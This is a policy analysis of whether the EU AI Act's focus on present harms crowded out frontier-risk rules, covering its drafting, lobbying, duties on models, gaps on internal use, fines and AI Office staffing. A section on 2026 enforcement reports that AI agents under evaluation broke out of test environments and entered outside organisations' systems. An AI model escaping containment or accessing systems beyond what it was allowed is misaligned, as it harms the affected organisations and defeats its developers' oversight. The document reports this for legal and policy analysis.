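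In December 2022 the Council adopted a common position that would apply some of the high-risk requirements to developers of general-purpose systems. The position left the details for the Commission to work out later, and it exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

The European Parliament had been debating the same problem since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made it urgent. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. In April twelve members of Parliament published an open letter calling for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, after experts warned that the technology could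 become dangerous (SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023)).

Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default and instead created a separate category for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers of these models would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that content was machine-made and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

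Final talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission then moved closer to what people worried about catastrophe wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that by October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", which would have covered about ten companies and included regular outside vetting. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. It gave all developers of general-purpose models some duties and added stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

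The objections that politicians and governments reportedly raised had little to do with protecting job applicants or borrowers. Voss thought the scope was too wide, and the French government wanted room for a European AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory says that much of the debate after 2021 was about which applications should be high-risk and who should check them. That work took time, but the Council still took up general-purpose models within seven months of the proposal.

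### What lobbying can explain

Technology companies tried hard to keep these duties out of the Act or make them lighter. Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. In a July 2022 paper, the company said that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for such systems to meet. That autumn, Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI.

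The campaign then turned to Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI that members registered in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. The counts don't measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, and they come from an organisation that exists to expose corporate influence. Its documents are more useful because they record what companies asked for. In September, for example, Microsoft wanted the Act to exempt foundation models "not placed on the market", which would have left internal deployment outside the rules for those models.

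European companies had their own objections, and 150 of them warned of disproportionate costs in an open letter. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the new French developer Mistral AI, helped start the letter. Social Europe reports that after French, German and Italian officials met with industry in October, the German economy minister Robert Habeck called for "innovation-friendly" rules that included general-purpose AI. His government also had a domestic developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

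Lobbying is a poor explanation for the omission of general-purpose models from the first draft, though it is a strong one for the delays and weaker text between 2022 and 2023. The documented campaign against duties on these models began after the Council had proposed such duties, more than a year after the Commission left them out. Companies did lobby while the Commission was drafting the Act, but according to Schyns, they were then asking to assess their own high-risk systems.

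The companies' arguments give the crowding-out claim some support, because they relied on the law's use-based design. According to minutes of a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and Corporate Europe Observatory says that OpenAI had made the same argument just before it released ChatGPT. Google wanted rules to apply to the most capable foundation models only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. These requests sounded consistent with the law because it already classified AI by use. This was a real drawback of the Commission's choice, though the companies were defending a type of rule and not claiming that harm to job applicants mattered more than catastrophe.

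On 13 October 2023 Microsoft told governments that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models", a position that someone worried about catastrophe might also take. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft's aim was to free less powerful models from any duties. A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier.

Companies lobbied against the present-harm rules as well as the rules on models, so they were trying to reduce both kinds of protection rather than trade one for the other. Many wanted to decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. By late October, negotiators had agreed in principle to allow this self-assessment under certain conditions, despite a critical opinion from Parliament's lawyers. More than a hundred civil society groups called it a dangerous loophole.

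### Researchers of present harms wanted models covered

The most important evidence against the crowding-out claim comes from people who work on discrimination and surveillance. In April 2023, while Parliament was still settling its position, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) urged the EU not to exempt developers of general-purpose models. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the brief with researchers from several other organisations, and it had 57 institutional and individual signatories by the Mozilla Foundation's count. Gebru had co-written the facial recognition research that the White Paper cited for an example of bias, and she is one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction.

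The brief recommends a broad definition that extends well beyond chatbots to any model that someone could adapt to a range of high-risk uses, such as predicting patients' health risks or allocating welfare benefits. It says the law should apply from the collection of training data onwards and hold developers accountable for their data and design choices. It opposes the Council's exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions, because they could use a line of legal text to pass all responsibility to smaller firms that can't inspect the model. It also warns that relying on narrow benchmark tests could turn oversight into a box-ticking exercise, and calls for wide consultation on how to evaluate models.

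If a model has absorbed racist associations from its training data, the brief argues, they can reappear in every product built on it, and the makers of those products cannot fully remove them. A regulator who cares only about fair hiring therefore has a reason to regulate the underlying model, which contradicts the idea that concern about discrimination naturally leads to use-based rules. Gebru had been involved in this argument since before 2023. Schyns reports that, before the Council's negotiations over the French proposal, Google had fired her after she published a paper on the harms of general-purpose AI.

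The brief came two years after the Commission's proposal, so we can't infer from it what its signatories would have asked for in 2020. The harms it names are also present ones, including hate speech, leaks of personal information and mass scraping of photographs, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. A law written only to satisfy this brief might require tests for stereotypes and good documentation of training data, but not tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

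The two camps nevertheless asked for much of the same thing in 2023. In its position paper for the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2023) also wanted a definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to cover systems that could create dangerous chemicals or plan over long periods. AlgorithmWatch, which told readers two years later not to focus on AGI, backed the AI Now brief. When Parliament adopted its narrower rules on foundation models in June, Sarah Chander of the network European Digital Rights complained that they covered such systems only "to a limited extent".

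## Does the EU AI Act now leave frontier risks under-addressed?

Unlike the 2021 draft, the final Act puts duties on the companies that build the most capable models as well as on those that sell hiring software. The claim that Europe still neglects frontier risk therefore depends on gaps in those duties, and there are some. A developer may have no duties under the Act for a model it uses only inside its own company, and when AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, it was unclear whether the Act covered such tests. But these gaps support the crowding-out claim only if attention to hiring, credit and similar uses helped cause them.

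### Two sets of duties

The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. They cover AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Before selling such a system, the provider must set up a process for managing its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and make sure the system is accurate enough for its purpose and people can oversee it. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance.

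The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which is a tenth of California's threshold.

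A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the presumption applies. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The developer of the larger model may argue that it isn't dangerous enough to count, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable.

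Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks the models pose. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. These duties still apply if a model is published under an open licence.

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
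| What triggers the duties | Intended use, or being part of a regulated product | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Who has most of the duties | The system's provider, with some for the organisation using it | The model's provider |
| Main regulator | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
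| Highest fine for breaking them | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the large-scale harms that the Act's model duties address, including cyberattacks, models that escape human control, large-scale manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. City Journal's complaint that the Act does surprisingly little about the most catastrophic risks is therefore hard to defend as a description of the law's text.

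### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes these duties in only a few lines. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show compliance another way.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks:

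- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Signatories must also consider whether the model poses any other systemic risk, for instance to public health or fundamental rights.

A signatory first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. For cyberattacks, one level might be reached when a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. The company then tests each model, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and compares the result with its own limits. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards, or delay or withdraw the model. It reports all this to the AI Office before release, and in most cases independent evaluators must test the model too.

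The Code also gives signatories two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health, rights or property.

The Code's weak point is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, as under SB 53. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but the Code sets no fixed limit on, for example, how much a model may help someone make a pathogen.

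OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Three cases

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. From 2 December 2027 it will have to check its data for bias, document the software and design it so that a recruiter can understand and override the ranking. An employer using the software will have to put a competent person in charge and tell applicants about it. A public hospital will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it, though a private shop would not need to do so for its hiring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still seeking comments on a draft template for this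 assessment. If the Lyon firm built its software on a general-purpose model, the model's developer must already give the firm information about the model's abilities and limits.

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Europe. The Act gives the company duties that the 2021 draft would not have. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which may be well before training ends. It must also test the model and reduce the systemic risks, both before and after release.

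The third case is the same model a few months earlier, when the company's engineers use it to write code and run experiments but customers don't yet have access. The company may already have had to notify the Commission. Whether its other duties have begun depends on what counts as placing a model on the market.

### When is a model on the market?

The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or "put them into service", which includes building a system for their own use. For general-purpose models, the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I* mentions only placing them on the market. A supermarket chain that writes its own software to rank job applicants therefore has a provider's duties even if it never sells the software, while a developer that uses a frontier model only internally may not have those duties.

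Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and studies how to govern them, notes in its analysis of internal deployment that someone could use the missing words to argue that the Act doesn't cover internal use of a general-purpose model. It treats the point as uncertain.

The best argument that the Act covers some internal use of models comes from recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply to other internal uses. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission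 lists some internal use as an example of making a model available on the EU market.

However, a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which discusses a later EU law, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, though authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

How much of a gap remains depends on how the developer uses the model:

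- If the model is already on sale in Europe, the developer has the model duties even when its own staff are the ones using it.
- If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a product that Europeans buy, the developer probably has duties, but only if that work counts as "essential" to the product.
- If researchers in California use a model only to design its successor, and the company never releases it, the Act may not apply at all. This is the clearest gap.

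A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Apollo Research reads this as covering only the period before any deployment, even an internal one. On that reading, a company could not keep the exemption by calling a model "in development" while hundreds of its engineers relied on it every day.

Some model duties also begin before release. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission's guidance recognises that certain duties, including notification, relate to the development stage. The article on systemic risk also requires providers to address risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the company releases the model, the Commission can later ask what it did during development, but this helps much less if the damage happens first.

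If Anthropic is right about the dangers of using its models internally, the risk from misaligned models is greatest in internal use, where the Act is least certain to apply.

Attention to hiring or credit probably didn't cause the Act's gap on internal use of models. The Act covers employers that build hiring software for their own use, so its drafters had wording that would cover internal use but didn't apply it to models. Product-safety law is a better explanation, because it mostly concerns goods that someone supplies to others. Lobbying is another possible explanation. Microsoft asked for an exemption for models that were not on the market, though its request may not have decided the wording.

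### The agents that left their tests

The legal uncertainty became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes how, during an OpenAI evaluation that began on 9 July, an agent left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. At an October meeting, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

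Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays his comments, also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

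Scannell's reading is closer to the words of the Act. Affecting the European market isn't the same as placing a model on it, and the exemption for testing doesn't exclude tests that go wrong. The exemption does exclude testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly describes an accidental break-in.

The Commission has a stronger argument if any of the models was already on the market when the company tested it, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. From then on, the developer must deal with the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents, including those in its own tests.

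If Scannell is right, an unreleased model could escape its developer's control and break into a European company's computers without any breach of the AI Act, though ordinary hacking law would still apply. The Commission reads the Act as applying after the escape. But because the official promised not to enforce it during testing, nobody would check the containment beforehand, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent loss of control.

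Still, neither side blames this weakness on the rules for hiring or credit. Scannell says the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, which attributes the weakness to timing. Negotiators finished in 2023, when few politicians had heard of an AI agent.

### What the fines say about priorities

The Act's best-known penalty is a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, which the Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes as the top of a range that depends on the type of violation. Article 99 reserves that maximum for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, so frontier developers don't risk it for failing to evaluate a model or report an incident.

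Article 99 caps fines for breaches of most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same cap for providers of general-purpose models. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the cap is the 3% figure.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines would be:

| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice | 7% | €1.4 billion |
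| Breaking most high-risk duties | 3% | €600 million |
| Breaking the duties on general-purpose models | 3% | €600 million |
| Giving national authorities misleading information about an AI system | 1% | €200 million |

Providers of general-purpose models face a higher maximum fine than other companies for misleading the regulator. If they ignore a request for information or give a misleading answer, they can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

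The 7% ceiling on fines for banned practices gives the crowding-out claim a little support. Every practice on the banned list is a present harm or close to one, including the two added in 2026, which cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Act doesn't ban any practice specific to frontier models, such as releasing one without testing whether it can help build a weapon. The maximum fine for skipping those tests is less than half the maximum for social scoring.

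But this difference is between bans and duties. A company that is careless with hiring software faces the same maximum fine as a careless frontier developer, so the fines are not evidence that legislators considered bias in hiring more important than catastrophe. Besides fining a developer, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than €600 million.

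### The duties on hiring software come later

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Frontier developers' duties therefore took effect 28 months before the date set for sellers of recruitment software. The gap is 16 months if counted from when the Commission can fine frontier developers.

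The EU delayed its rules on AI in hiring and credit by more than a year but kept the dates for its rules on the most capable models. This timetable doesn't fit well with the claim that attention to present harms delays frontier rules. For about two years, the Act comes close to the order that City Journal wanted, with rules on catastrophic risk first and broader rules later.

A supporter of the claim could reply that the crowding out happened earlier, when legislators spent most of their time on the list of high-risk uses and left the model rules short and vague. The timetable doesn't rule that out, but it is strong evidence that the focus on present harms is not now delaying the frontier rules.

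The delay to the hiring rules also had little to do with frontier risks such as biological weapons or escaping agents. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it proposed the delay after consultations during 2025 revealed problems in putting the law into practice, including that the technical standards companies needed were late. Industry had also complained for years about the cost of the high-risk rules.

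### Rights groups say the opposite

Human rights organisations say the Code prioritises catastrophic risks over the harm AI already does to people. An early draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Critics including Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, objected that this made human rights optional.

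The final Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. But signatories must always assess the four named risks, while they can decide for themselves that discrimination by their model isn't a systemic risk. Three of the four named risks are the kinds of danger that people worried about catastrophe have campaigned on for years.

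The postponement makes the difference larger. Suppose a model rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's. Its developer might decide the effect is too small or too uncertain to be a systemic risk, and a company selling recruitment software built on the model has no high-risk duties until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act may not require anyone to test for the problem, although discrimination law still protects applicants.

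Defenders of the Code's choice can say that the high-risk rules are the better place to address discrimination, because its effects depend so much on how an employer uses a model. That division was reasonable when both sets of rules were due by August 2026, but it is less convincing now that the high-risk rules are late. Even so, it's hard to conclude from the Code that concern about bias crowded out attention to biological weapons or loss of control.

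Rights groups have kept their influence, though. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still had no access, while Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* took this as a sign that European regulators relied on companies to volunteer access.

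OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. They include evaluating models, restricting market access and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. One asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The other asked about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the first set went to about 10 companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright figure at more than 30.

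The Commission questioned more companies about copyright than about safety, but this is weak evidence of crowding out. It sent both sets of questions at about the same time, the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summaries, and few companies build models advanced enough for the safety questions to apply.

After the incidents, the Commission paid more attention to frontier risk. etailment reports that in September a spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission announced it was building its own secure facilities for testing models. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen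 told the panel the first requests had included questions about whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

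In November the AI Office asked the two companies more specific questions, which the panel had helped to write. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

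The Commission's questions don't settle whether the Act covers tests. Hardwareluxx noted that by mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. In November it announced only further questions. If it fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents, the company could challenge the decision in court, and judges would have to decide what "placing on the market" means.

People who worry about catastrophic risk mostly wanted the EU to make its existing rules work. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, several organisations, including Segerie's CeSIA, called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie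 de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the Finnish and Estonian governments similarly asked, before a meeting of EU leaders that month, for the EU to have its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, as well as measures for responding to serious AI incidents.

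## Do rules on present harms use up regulators' staff and time?

Testing a frontier model takes specialists, and the EU has few of them. If people who could do that work are checking hiring software instead, that is the simplest form of crowding out. The three conditions from the invented legislature also apply to staff: both jobs must need the same people, those people must be scarce, and any time saved on present harms must be likely to go to frontier models.

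### Who enforces what in the EU

Different governments pay for the two kinds of enforcement. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that each country must name at least two authorities. One approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and the other checks systems already on the market and can impose fines.

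The Polish government therefore pays the official in Warsaw who checks a recruitment tool. If Poland abolished her job, the AI Office would not gain a post.

EU countries also seem to be further behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. Governments must also report their authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission every two years, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Those reports would be the best guide to the resources that go into enforcing the rules on present harms.

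National authorities could still compete with the AI Office for recruits. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. If all 27 EU countries each hired five engineers to check high-risk systems, they would take 135 people from that pool. But most of this hiring probably hasn't happened yet, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

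The Digital Omnibus reduces this separation. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If OpenAI sold recruitment software that ran on its own model, the AI Office would have to check both that the software followed the hiring rules and whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

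Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warned before the Omnibus became law that these extra tasks would worsen the office's staff shortage. The Commission did plan for some of the work. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new AI products. If the office takes on the tasks without those hires, the case for the crowding-out claim will be much stronger than it has been so far.

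### Where the AI Office's staff work

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff. Virkkunen put the number at more than 140 in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament before the August 2026 enforcement date, and a Commission official later said it was about 145. The office has therefore reached roughly the planned size that Eunews (2024) reported when the office was being set up.

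The AI Office's AI Safety unit, known as A.3, checks how companies assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. Virkkunen said it had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Press counts from July 2026 are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico's reporting, gives 37. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the office, but they may be the unit's existing staff, since the numbers are so close.

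The unit can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts. They advise the office, can alert it to systemic risks and may carry out evaluations for it, but they do not replace full-time staff.

Nearly everyone who follows the office thinks it has too few people for frontier models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission again faced criticism in October 2026 over the resources and pace of enforcement. The second condition, scarcity, is therefore easy to accept.

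It is harder to show that the rest of the office works on present harms. Politis reports that the two enforcement units, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, had 71 people in total in July 2026. That leaves about 70 others, some of them managers and advisers. Most of the others presumably work in the remaining four units, which deal with robotics and research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Much of that work is helping Europeans build and use AI. Someone looking for posts to move to frontier safety would find about twice as many outside the two enforcement units as in Regulation and Compliance.

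Enforcement has also been growing. In December 2024 Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who had objected to treating text generators as high-risk, counted about 85 people in the office, only about 30 of them working on the Act. If his figure is comparable with the later count, enforcement staff more than doubled in about a year and a half.

### The standards ran late and the Code mostly didn't

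Two drafting efforts ran at the same time in 2024 and 2025, one mostly about uses of AI and the other about models. If work on present harms were delaying work on frontier risk, the effort on models should have fallen behind.

The first was the technical standards for high-risk systems. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms, so in 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to provide the detail engineers need, with a deadline of April 2025. Their joint committee had to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the Commission has endorsed a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding part of the law.

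The committee missed the deadline. Its members are mostly volunteers sent by national standards bodies, and many work for companies with a stake in the result. They have to reach broad agreement on a text, collect comments on it in each country, address them and then hold a vote. This process is slow even for subjects engineers have understood for decades, and nobody had written a European standard on topics such as how to check recruitment data for effects on fundamental rights.

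Work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The Commission published the final text just over nine months later, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. But the experts could settle a disagreement by choosing a wording, without waiting for national bodies to vote.

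The present-harm side fell far behind while the frontier side nearly kept to its timetable, which fits poorly with the idea that the first delayed the second. The Code might still have been better or earlier if nobody had been working on standards, but only if the two efforts needed some of the same people.

At the Commission, a few people probably did work on both the Code and the standards. Unit A.3 produced the Code, according to tportal, while the standards fit better in Unit A.2, Regulation and Compliance. But the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advert for a legal officer in A.2, lists both codes of practice and standards among the job's tasks. The advert appeared after the Code was finished, so it is only indirect evidence of who did what in 2025.

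The clearest case of someone dividing their time between high-risk standards and frontier models is Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. Unit A.3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Sioli ran it herself. Throughout the drafting of the Code, she managed the unit while also being responsible for everything else the office did. High-risk standards took her time away from frontier models, but so did unrelated work such as robotics funding, and the underlying problem was that the unit head's post was empty.

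The strain may have been greater for small organisations outside the Commission. A campaign group with two AI specialists can't easily attend standards meetings and comment on every draft of a code. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* says that civil society groups and many academics work with limited and uncertain funding, and need predictable timetables to plan their staff time.

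That letter is about the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives civil society and industry a formal voice. The Forum was also late, and the signatories were still waiting for it in April 2026. The Scientific Panel, which is more concerned with frontier models, started slowly too and first met only around the middle of 2026. Since both bodies were late, general slowness in Brussels is a simpler explanation than competition between them.

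### How many people could switch?

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts in its AI Office, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allows. A.2 and A.3 will recruit from the same pool of candidates, with placement depending on each candidate's strengths and the office's "evolving needs" (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

The two kinds of work look similar for lawyers, paralegals and project managers. A legal officer needs experience with EU digital law, competition law or product safety, and could investigate either a recruitment firm or a frontier developer. The technical jobs are more specialised, and the call distinguishes people who audit systems for compliance from people who red-team models, secure model weights or understand chemical and biological risks. Someone who can calculate whether software rejects too many women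 may not know how to judge a model's advice on growing a virus.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If A.3, the safety unit, has 37 of the 71 people, A.2 has the other 34. A.3 is then 123 people short of Pour Demain's target of 160, though this slightly overstates the shortfall because A.2 also does some work on general-purpose models. The number of people who could move to testing models is 34 multiplied by the share of A.2's time spent on present harms and by the share of those people who have the right skills. Both shares are guesses, so the table gives results for several values.

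| Share of A.2's time on present harms | Share who could test models for cyber or biological risk | People who could move | Part of the shortfall they would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | One in ten | 1.7 | 1% |
| Half | One in three | 5.7 | 5% |
| Half | All | 17 | 14% |
| All | All | 34 | 28% |

The first two rows are more realistic, because A.2 also works on general-purpose models and its advertised post is for a lawyer. On those assumptions, dropping all of A.2's work on present harms would add two to six testers. The last row assumes that every lawyer is a capable red-teamer, and even then nearly three-quarters of the gap would remain.

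The result changes if lawyers are the bottleneck. After the July incidents, somebody had to turn questions about containment into formal requests that would survive a challenge in court. If half of A.2's time goes to present harms and eight in ten of its people could do legal or administrative work on frontier cases, about 14 could move, a big increase for a unit of 37. This is the best version of the crowding-out claim for Brussels, and testing it would require records of staff time during autumn 2026. But most complaints about the office's staffing are about technical experts.

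The Commission can't easily use extra money to hire technical experts either. Transformer found recent posts at the office with lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so it can't combine five lawyers' salaries to hire one expensive researcher. Recruitment takes months, and candidates accept other offers while they wait. All staff must be EU citizens. These obstacles would remain if the Commission abolished its work on high-risk systems, and some of the posts it freed would stay empty.

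It might also spend the savings elsewhere. Under the July call, the Commission may reduce, postpone or cancel the recruitment depending on the budget. That budget and the political pressure to cut it have little to do with bias.

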